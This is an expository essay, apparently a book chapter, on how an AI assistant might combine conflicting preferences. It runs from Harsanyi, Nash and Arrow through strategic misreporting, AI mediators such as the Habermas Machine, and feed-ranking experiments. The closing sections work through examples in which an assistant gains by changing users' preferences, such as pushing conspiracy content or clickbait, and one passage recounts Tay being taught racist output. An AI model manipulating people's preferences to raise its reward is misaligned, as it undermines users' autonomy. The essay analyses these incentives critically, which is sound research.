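The most obvious rule is to add up everyone's values and choose the option with the highest total. Many economists had abandoned this idea by the middle of the twentieth century, as the economist John Harsanyi acknowledged at the start of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He revived it with a theorem that has three premises, put here in terms of the assistant:

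1. Each person ranks gambles by their expected value, using some set of numbers for the outcomes. Ana, for example, prefers Low, at 6, to a coin flip between Loud and Quiet, which is worth 5 to her on average.
2. The assistant, when it chooses for the group, also ranks gambles by their expected value, using numbers of its own.
3. Whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the assistant.

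The assistant's value for each option must therefore be a weighted sum of everyone's values, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. By the third premise, the assistant's value for a gamble can depend only on the gamble's value to Ana and its value to Ben. If the assistant flips a coin between two options, the gamble's value to Ana is halfway between her values for the options, and the same holds for Ben and the assistant. So the assistant's value must change in a straight line as Ana's and Ben's values change, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

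The theorem does not determine the weights. If the third premise is strengthened slightly, so that the assistant favours any change that helps someone and hurts no one, then all the weights must be positive. Equal weights require a further assumption, and they mean little unless Ana's and Ben's numbers are in the same units.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. If Low were unavailable, Loud, Quiet and a coin flip between them would each add up to 10, so an assistant that follows the sum would have no reason to flip a coin instead of giving Ben his way every night. Many people would think the coin flip fairer. According to Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls also objected to the numbers themselves, arguing that values derived from gambles show only people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance.

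Another rule multiplies values instead of adding them. The mathematician John Nash derived it for two people bargaining. It selects the option with the largest product of their gains over a fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose the fallback is an argument that ruins the evening, and both flatmates value it at 0.

| | Quiet | Low | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 6 | 10 |
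| Ben | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Product | 0 | 42 | 0 |

Both rules pick Low, which leaves Ana 4 short of her best option and Ben 3 short of his.

The rules don't always agree. If Ben valued Low at 2 instead of 7, the sums would be 10, 8 and 10, so Low would come last. But the products would be 0, 12 and 0, so Low would still win under Nash's rule. The product is zero whenever somebody gains nothing, so Nash's rule favours options that give everyone something.

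Nash's rule also works when the two sets of numbers are in different units. If we double all of Ana's values, the sums become 10, 19 and 20, so Loud has the highest sum. The products become 0, 84 and 0, so Nash's rule still selects Low. But the result depends heavily on the fallback. If Ana dreads arguments and values the fallback at −20, with her other values as they were originally, her gains are 20, 26 and 30. The products are then 200, 182 and 0, and Ben gets Quiet. Ana does worse because she has more to lose from an argument. Real bargaining may work this way, but it is a strange way for Ana's own assistant to treat her.

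### Arrow's theorem

Both rules need numbers. Rankings are much easier to collect, but they aren't always enough to settle a choice by majority vote. Suppose three people vote on three films. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever film they pick, a majority would rather watch another one.

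Arrow proved that the problem isn't confined to majority voting. He considered every procedure that takes each person's ranking of a fixed set of alternatives, with ties allowed, and produces a comparison of those alternatives for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a procedure might meet:

1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
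2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle like the one with the films.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranking puts *x* above *y*.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of *x* against *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*.

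The theorem states that if there are more than two alternatives, no procedure satisfies all five conditions.

Adding values avoids the theorem by dropping Arrow's restriction that the procedure receives only rankings. When Ben's value for Low fell from 7 to 2, neither his ranking nor Ana's changed, but Low moved from above Quiet to below it in the summed values. No procedure that uses only rankings could respond to that change.

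Arrow imposed the restriction because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the economist Amartya Sen showed that even if we know how strong each person's preferences are on that person's own scale, the impossibility remains unless we can also compare strengths between people. Nash's rule avoids that comparison but breaks the independence condition. Ana's dread of arguments changed the choice from Low to Quiet, although neither flatmate had changed their mind about those two options.

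People can also grade options as good, acceptable or poor instead of ranking them. With an odd number of people, ranking the options by their median grade satisfies all five conditions when they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left this possibility out. But grading works only if everyone means roughly the same thing by "good". If Ana calls anything short of perfect "poor" and Ben calls anything bearable "good", their grades contain no more usable information than their rankings, and a result very similar to Arrow's applies.

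### Whether the assistant can compare strengths

An assistant that learns only from behaviour can't tell whether Ana cares more than Ben does, because her 73 evenings of Loud didn't separate how much she cares from how consistently she chooses. The assistant can set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 10, but this treats them as caring equally about the evening's music, which nothing in their behaviour supports.

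Suppose music matters twice as much to Ana, so that on a common scale her values are 0, 12 and 20. Her choices could be the same as before, but the sum now favours Loud. If music matters more than twice as much to Ben, the sum favours Quiet. Watching the flatmates gamble wouldn't reveal these differences either, because doubling all of a person's numbers doesn't change how that person ranks gambles.

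Putting everyone on the same scale is still a reasonable policy because it gives each person a similar say, and the cap at 10 stops someone with limitless wants from dominating the sum. In the flat, the comparison doesn't need to be precise, because Low has the highest sum as long as one of Ana's units is worth between 0.5 and 1.75 of Ben's.

Harsanyi thought that we make such rough comparisons all the time. If he had a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, he would try to work out which of his friends would enjoy it most. He attributed differences in taste to people's genes, education and experience, acting through psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Somebody who knew those laws could calculate how much a friend would enjoy the concert. We know very little about these laws and often make mistakes, but Harsanyi argued that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless.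 Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends such comparisons, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a kind of unit.

Harsanyi was less confident about unusual tastes. If a group of people claimed to love an obscure form of abstract art that did nothing for him, he might be unable to tell whether they enjoyed it greatly or were deceiving themselves. Ben may have similar trouble with Ana's music.

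These comparisons need evidence beyond choices, and the simplest way to get it is to ask people how much they care. But once people know that their answers will affect the outcome, they have a reason to exaggerate.

### What people do when they know the machine is learning

Suppose the assistant adds up Ana's and Ben's numbers without limiting how high they can be. Ana can get Loud by reporting 20 for it, which makes the sums 10, 13 and 20. Ben can then report 30 for Quiet, and the two can keep raising their numbers indefinitely.

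A limit of 10 stops this bidding war, but people can still gain by misreporting their values within the limit. Suppose Ben minded loud music slightly less and valued Loud at 1. Honest reports would give sums of 10, 13 and 11, and Low would win. If Ana reported Low as 3 instead of 6, the sums would be 10, 10 and 11, and she would get Loud. Multiplying the values instead of adding them wouldn't prevent this. If Ana reported Low as 1, the products would be 0, 7 and 10, and Loud would win again.

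The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that the problem is general. If a procedure has more than two possible outcomes and involves no chance, either one person can dictate the result or someone has no strategy that is best whatever the others do. Adding chance helps only a little. The only procedures that then give everyone such a strategy are random mixtures of procedures that allow just two outcomes and procedures in which one person chooses.

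*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies this result to machines that learn from people's demonstrations. In these games, one machine acts for several people, each with a private reward function. The machine is designed to maximise a combination of these functions, such as their sum, while each person tries to maximise her own. In the assistance game with one person, she and the machine share the same reward function, so she has reason to teach it accurately. With several people, a demonstration works like a vote, and a person can misrepresent her preferences to get a result she likes better.

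A common way of learning from demonstrations pools everyone's behaviour and fits one reward function to it using the noisy-choice rule. The machine then matches the average of the demonstrations on the features the designer chose to track. For example, suppose the stereo's dial runs from 0 to 10, Ana's ideal volume is 8 and Ben's is 4. If both demonstrate honestly, the assistant settles on 6. Ana would have to demonstrate 12 to bring the average up to 8, but the dial stops at 10, so she turns it to 10 and gets 7. Ben responds by turning it down to 0. The assistant settles on 5, and has learned only that Ana likes it louder than Ben does.

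Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with two people. When the two wanted similar things, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first wanted something that the second had no interest in, the second got a better result from a misleading demonstration. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a second paper with the same main title, gives an algorithm that quickly computes the best misleading demonstration for this learning method, so the difficulty of finding one can't be relied on as a safeguard.

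The researchers compare the problem to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from the people who talked to it. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples. The researchers argue that this happened because the pranksters had nothing to lose by sending these messages, and that it wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

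The paper's proposed remedy is to learn from actions that have consequences for the person who takes them. Suppose each flatmate picks an option and lives with it for four evenings, and the assistant then chooses for one evening. If Ben picks anything other than Quiet, he loses at least 3 on each of the four evenings, or 12 in total. He could gain at most 10 from influencing the assistant, so he does better by choosing honestly. So does Ana, who would lose at least 16 by pretending. The paper proves more generally that honesty is the best strategy under any rule when a person's own demonstration matters enough compared with what the machine does afterwards.

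This could require a lot of demonstration. In the grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when the demonstration mattered more than 100 times as much as the machine's behaviour, and a machine whose behaviour matters so little isn't very useful as an assistant. Smaller stakes in one's own actions still help. In a vote with three people and three options, a third of a voter's possible preferences give her some reason to vote strategically. This falls to a ninth if her own vote matters as much to her as the group's decision.

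Honest demonstrations also omit information the assistant needs, because each person demonstrates only their favourite option. Ana will demonstrate Loud and Ben will demonstrate Quiet, but neither will demonstrate Low. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value but is nobody's favourite, so a machine that sees only favourites can miss it however long it watches.

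To get around this, the researchers let people take turns choosing and grant each person a given option only once. People would rather have good things sooner, so they choose options in order of preference and reveal their whole ranking. The machine then picks an option at random, with better odds for options that people chose early. Even in the worst case, the best possible sum exceeds the average result by a factor that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of options. But rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. If Ana and Ben followed this procedure, the machine would pick Low only about 30% of the time, and the expected sum would be about 10.9 instead of 13.

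If the assistant overcame these difficulties and knew both flatmates' true values on a common scale, it would choose Low. It could defend that choice because Low has the highest total and leaves neither flatmate with their worst option. But Low is still a compromise, and the two would still score 1 on Kierans and colleagues' measure. A rule for combining preferences doesn't change the options or anyone's values, so it can find a fair compromise but can't produce a conflict-free target where none exists.

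## Systems tested for bringing people closer to agreement

Several research teams have tested systems that try to do more than pick a compromise such as Low. Some draft something intended to be acceptable to both sides, while others change what each side reads about the other. If people seem closer together afterwards, they may have found an option they already shared, settled for a compromise that leaves the conflict in place, or changed their minds.

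### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a mediator they had built from language models at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree.

About five people take part, and they never speak to each other. Each privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model turns the paragraphs into a batch of draft "group statements". A second model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts to show the participants. They rank these themselves and write criticisms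 of the winner, and the machine produces revised statements for another vote. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

A follow-up by many of the same researchers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed more to people's approval than any other part of the system. It also explains why the machine uses rankings. An earlier system combined predictions of how strong people's preferences were, but strength is hard to compare between people and easy to exaggerate, as it was for the flatmates.

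To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateur mediators. The machine's statements averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

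Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which a machine that had not seen the criticisms wrote some of the revised statements. People ranked the statements that took account of the criticisms higher.

### What changed in the groups

Approving a statement is different from agreeing on the issue, and Tessler and colleagues measured the second separately. Before and after each session, participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers then calculated an index for each group:

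group agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |

A group of five scores 20 when split three to two and 60 when split four to one, so each person who joins the larger side adds 40 points. The index rose by about 8 points on average, the same rise we would see if one person switched to the larger side in one of every five discussions and nobody else moved.

In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and the index did not change, so exposure to other views wasn't enough by itself. Positions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the mediation procedure may matter more than whether a person or a machine writes the statement.

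Participants' own accounts suggest a mixture of causes. After 30% of discussions they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and after 60% they said it hadn't changed. They also said 67% of the time that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. If the same people answered both questions, then in at least 27% of cases participants said both that their view hadn't changed and that the group statement expressed it better. Those people seem to have found existing common ground. There was also compromise. When the researchers placed every text on a line from disagreement to agreement, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions.

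They used the same line to check whether the machine favored the majority. Dissenters made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the criticisms, which was more than their share of the group. The participants themselves tended to move toward the majority. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority side grew 29% to 32% of the time and the minority side 20% to 26%.

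The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused these changes. They surveyed people immediately before and after the discussions, so the study didn't measure whether anyone still held their new view a week later.

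### Criticisms and successors

The same team ran both the original experiments and the repeat, and their follow-up cites no replication by anyone else. It also lists unsolved problems. The experiments used groups of five, and in a much larger group a machine designed to win approval might produce short, bland statements. One suggestion is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then repeat the process with groups of tables. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, which would bias the simulated election against them.

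Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern, according to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. They argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, so they may have approved of them partly because the source seemed neutral. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), by contrast, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics don't take part, a public assembly that uses AI will find common ground among the people who trust it.

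According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a similar argument by a critic named Volpe, who says that Habermas never made consensus the goal of discussion, and that a system built to maximise consensus may work against people's freedom to reason for themselves.

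In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. *Habermolt* (2026), a successor to the machine, reduces that role further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that people's participation is limited because they still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. Using representatives would save them a great deal of time. But if Ana's and Ben's representatives reach an agreement while both flatmates are at work, neither flatmate has changed their mind, and the agreement is a prediction that they would accept it.

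### When people agree on the wording but not on what they want

Suppose the Habermas Machine drafted this statement for the flat: "Music is an important part of home life, and we should play it with consideration for each other." Ana and Ben could both strongly endorse it. But it would not specify how loud the assistant should play the music tonight, and their values for Quiet, Low and Loud would not change. A statement can win approval because it leaves out what people are fighting over, so training a machine to maximise approval can reward that omission.

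The participants also had little reason to resist, because the voting age stayed the same whatever they signed. When a statement would decide something, people may misrepresent their opinions to influence it, as the flatmates did with the volume dial. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues say they don't know whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes.

They reply that common ground was never supposed to settle everything. They use the term for propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, and a good statement may say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. In the flat, if Ben needs quiet only before work, the statement could record that both want Loud on Fridays but still disagree about the other evenings. That would leave them a smaller conflict to bargain over.

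The reply works for statements like that one, but only if the machine writes them. The researchers found the statements informative in small groups. We would need to see what happens when people choose whether to approve a vague statement or a frank one and the outcome costs somebody money.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) comes closer to testing a conflict of interest, because its participants were dividing up points. Someone walked away in 26 of 55 disputes with an AI mediator (47%), compared with 29 of 50 with a human mediator (58%). With so few disputes, this gap could easily be due to chance. Negative emotion, as rated by a language model, showed a small but significant drop after the AI's messages but not after the human mediators' messages.

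In disputes where both sides could gain by trading, pairs with an AI mediator earned more points between them than pairs with a human one. Suppose two flatmates disagree about noise. Ana values loud weekends at 10 and loud weeknights at 4, while Ben values quiet weeknights at 10 and quiet weekends at 4. If they split both evenly, each gets 7. If Ana takes the weekends and Ben the weeknights, each gets 10. This is still a compromise, since each would get 14 by winning on everything, but it is much better than an even split. Finding it requires looking at what each person wants, not just finding wording that covers both positions.

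### Reducing hostility in people's feeds

Mediation also requires willing participants. Social media platforms can reach everyone else by reordering the posts they see, and the Twitter audit showed that ranking by engagement tends to favour angry and hostile posts. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce affective polarisation, which is dislike of people in the other party rather than disagreement with their policies.

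Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension. Whenever they opened their feed, a language model checked the political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as polarising.

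The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it pushed polarising posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, with a control group for each. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise. The true warming, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

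The experiment gave participants nothing to decide, so nobody found a shared option or accepted a compromise. The extension changed how participants felt about their opponents, and three-quarters of participants reported no effect on their experience of X. This resembles the assistant that turns up the volume a little each night, except that these participants had consented to be in a study. The result for the extra hostile posts complicates the comparison, because it suggests that an ordinary feed already influences people's feelings, and a platform has to put posts in some order.

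There are hints that the effect fades. Short surveys inside the feed showed a slightly larger warming of 3.2 degrees during the experiment, although the two estimates are too imprecise for the difference to mean much. In the same surveys, people who saw fewer polarising posts were also less angry and less sad, but the final survey showed no significant effect on either emotion.

### Bridging-based ranking

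Instead of pushing hostile posts down, a platform can promote posts that people on both sides approve of. This is bridging-based ranking. Here is an invented example with two political groups of equal size:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the right | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Attack on the left | 6% | 78% | 42% | 6% |
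| Report on flood defences | 40% | 38% | 39% | 38% |

A feed that ranked posts by average approval would put the report last, while one that ranked them by the lower figure would put it first. *Bridging Systems* (2023) gives a similar example and warns that real versions of both rankings can be far more sophisticated.

X already uses bridging for Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the feature, describes the algorithm, which uses past ratings to place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints rather than in fixed groups. A note scores well if people rate it as more helpful than their viewpoints would predict. Harvard's Ash Center argues that platforms should rank posts by bridging by default, but that other reforms are also needed.

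Bridging looks for content that people already agree on, so it is almost guaranteed to find agreement. It is harder to establish whether seeing such content changes how people feel about each other. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) distinguishes the signals used to select posts from the outcomes that show whether the selection did any good. Researchers usually measure those outcomes with surveys.

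The best recent test is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 people in the United States and changed their desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for several months around the 2024 election. Participants were assigned at random to a control group or to one of five algorithms:

- one promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
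- one did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage;
- one replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the two parties;
- one replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value;
- one added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small amount. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Part of this came from people cooling towards their own party, so they warmed to the other by less than 1.5 degrees.

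Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes in the plan, and the result passed only the usual 5% significance threshold, so it would be weak evidence alone. But all five algorithms had effects in the same direction, and the size is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The earlier Facebook and Instagram experiments that found no such effect had tested cruder changes, such as showing posts in chronological order.

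The algorithm that looked for posts both parties would value was the closest to bridging as the table defines it, and it had no significant effect by itself. Only two algorithms had significant effects by themselves, one that added news (0.044) and one that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones (0.042). The study was too small to show that these two were better than the rest. It also tested bridging only indirectly, because a language model predicted what an average Republican and an average Democrat would like, and the researchers had not systematically checked its predictions.

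Stray and colleagues found no significant change in empathy for the other side or in support for political violence. People became slightly more trusting of others in general but reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or challenges to stereotypes. Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. A system that chose feeds by how much users enjoyed them might therefore switch these off, even though they made people a little less hostile. The researchers say they wanted to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it.

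*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary of its own project, calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent, unlike the effects of a single conversation or quiz, which reduce polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average and then wear off. But the final survey took place while the new algorithms were still running. The results suggest that people don't get used to a gentler feed within a few months, but they don't show whether people would stay any warmer once the old feed came back. Members of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, another social network, where users will be able to choose them.

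## Why changing people can be the easiest way to satisfy them

The researchers who built the mediators and the gentler feeds meant to influence people, but an AI system can also do so without anyone intending it. A system scored on how well it satisfies people's preferences will score better with people who are easier to satisfy, and making someone easier to satisfy may take less work than giving them what they want now.

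### Ten loud evenings

Suppose the assistant adds up Ana's and Ben's values each evening and aims for the highest total over all the evenings it works for them. Low totals 13 an evening, while Quiet and Loud total 10 each. An assistant that can't affect the flatmates' tastes will play Low every evening.

Now suppose that ten evenings of Loud in a row would bring Ben to value Loud at 10, and that his new taste would last. Those ten evenings are worth 10 each, all of it Ana's. Every later evening of Loud is worth 20. Over *H* evenings, if *H* is at least 10, the totals are:

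always play Low: 13*H*

change Ben: 10 × 10 + 20(*H* − 10) = 20*H* − 100

| Evenings | Always play Low | Change Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 100 |
| 14 | 182 | 180 |
| 15 | 195 | 200 |
| 30 | 390 | 500 |
| 365 | 4,745 | 7,200 |

Each of the ten loud evenings before the change scores 3 points less than an evening at Low, or 30 less in all, and each evening after the change scores 7 more. So changing Ben gives a higher total than Low from the fifteenth evening on. The flat's conflict score, as Kierans and colleagues measure it, also falls from 1 to 0, because both flatmates now like Loud best.

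Ben changes only because we assumed he could. If eight evenings of Quiet would make Ana value Quiet at 10, the assistant would do better to change her instead. The person whose tastes are easier to change gives way, regardless of how good their case was.

The headphones from earlier would be worth 20 every evening from the first, or 20*H* in total, which is more than either plan. An assistant that can fully satisfy people's existing preferences gains nothing here by changing them. It has an incentive to change them when that is easier than changing the world to satisfy them.

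It also depends on whose values we use for the later evenings. By Ben's original values, Loud is worth 10 in total however often he hears it, so changing him loses 3 points an evening forever. The plan looks good only because we score everything after the change by the new Ben's values.

### A model in which wants can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the general problem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that makes a series of decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

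- *S*, the possible states of the outside world;
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person;
- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ.

Unlike θ in an assistance game, θ here can change in response to what the system does.

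A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person rates what happens, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods of learning reward functions don't separate these influences. A changed reward function in the model may therefore reflect either a considered change of mind or a passing bad mood.

Since there are now several reward functions, a designer has to choose which one scores each step. A natural choice is to score each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

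*U* = Σ *R*θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1

Here θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step *t*, and *H* is the horizon, the number of steps that the system takes into account. The assistant in the flat used this objective for the two flatmates together. A recommender system that learns by reinforcement to collect clicks comes close to it too, because each click comes from users as they are when they click. (The paper compares real-time reward with seven other objectives, each with problems of its own.)

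To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how the person would have developed without it, which is called the inaction baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that is optimal for it makes the person's reward function develop differently from the baseline. If Ben's taste would have stayed the same without the assistant, real-time reward creates an influence incentive in the flat when the horizon is at least 15 evenings. The baseline is harder to define for a social media feed because the feed has to show people something.

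### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's main example is an invented user called Bob. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing, he goes back to his usual self. He rates the two actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
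| Bob as he usually is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as his usual self. If the system leaves him alone for *H* steps, it receives a total of 10*H*. If it shows him the content at every step, it receives −100 at the first step, when he objects, and 100 at each later step, when he no longer does, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influencing him scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its advantage keeps growing as the horizon gets longer.

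The usual Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it to him, even when he is his usual self. No policy is best under both reward functions, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Someone defending real-time reward could reply that −100 is too small. If Bob would hate to spend years as a conspiracy theorist, his first rating should reflect all those years, and a large enough loss would cancel the incentive to influence him. But if the usual Bob may raise his number to prevent the influence, the conspiracy theorist Bob may raise his to secure it, and each can keep going higher than the other, as Ana and Ben could. The paper also raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone could put the two Bobs' values on a common scale, as real-time reward requires.

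In another of the paper's examples, the person prefers to be left alone both before and after being changed. In the original state, they value being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the altered state, the values are 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone yields a total of 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by changing the person because the altered version rates both options 20 points higher.

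The same arithmetic can describe influence that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100, and energised Diana rates it at 100. The best policy under real-time reward is to nudge her, for the same reason that it was best to influence Bob. So an influence incentive shows that a system would gain by changing someone, but we need other grounds to decide whether the change is bad.

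### When influence pays in the long run

All these numbers are invented, so it is fair to ask how much depends on them. The paper's Theorem 1 gives conditions under which real-time reward always creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and each action has a definite result, with no chance involved.
2. The person has two possible reward functions, an original one (θ₀) and a changed one (θ₁).
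3. The person moves from θ₀ to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state that it can reach, and never moves back.
4. After the change, some policy earns more per step in the long run than any policy could earn without the change.

In symbols, let *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step when the system follows policy π from state *s* with the person in cognitive state θ. The fourth condition requires a policy π and a number ε > 0 such that

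*r̄*(π, *s*′, θ₁) − max *r̄*(π₀, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

where *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*′ is the state just after the change, and the maximum is over every policy π₀ that never causes the change.

The proof generalises the calculation for the flat. Changing the person takes a limited number of steps, so the system can lose only a limited amount along the way. Afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average, and these gains eventually add up to more than the loss. Because the model is finite, there are only finitely many ways of leaving the person unchanged, so over a long enough horizon, changing the person does better than all of them.

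The flat meets these conditions if we treat the flatmates' combined values as one reward function and include the number of consecutive loud evenings in the state. The long-run average reward is 20 after the change and 13 without it. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the direct calculation gave the same result.

The fourth condition sets no minimum size for the gain. Suppose ten loud evenings raised Ben's value for Loud only from 0 to 3.1 and changed nothing else. Loud would then be worth 13.1 points an evening in total, 0.1 more than Low, and changing Ben would give a higher cumulative total from the 311th evening on. He would still like Loud least of the three options and would hear it every night, so the conflict would be as bad as before.

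Real people react unpredictably, and they often change back. The theorem doesn't cover those cases, but its reasoning suggests that influence matters most where a change lasts or where the system can easily maintain it.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

If planning over a long horizon rewards a system for influencing people, a designer could build systems that look only one step ahead. Researchers have disagreed about whether this helps, and Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

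A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing Ben takes ten evenings, an assistant trained on five-evening episodes can never carry out the plan. The same limit would stop a tutor from learning to teach anything that takes more than five lessons.

A longer horizon also gives the gains from influencing someone time to make up for the initial losses, as they did on the fifteenth evening in the flat and at the third step with Bob.

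But a longer horizon can also expose the costs of influence, and here a short one does harm. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets a better immediate response than honest news but leaves readers disillusioned with everything the system recommends. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a trusting reader values an honest headline at 3 and clickbait at 5, while a disillusioned reader values anything at 1. A system that considers only the next item will choose clickbait. Over ten items, clickbait from the start earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while honest headlines earn 30, so a system with the longer horizon will stay honest almost to the end. (It would do best of all to run nine honest headlines and finish with clickbait, for 32, because it doesn't count the disappointment that comes after the tenth item.)

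YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to stop rewarding clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn to build a compulsive habit, and there may be no safe length in between. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence is worthwhile for the system only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

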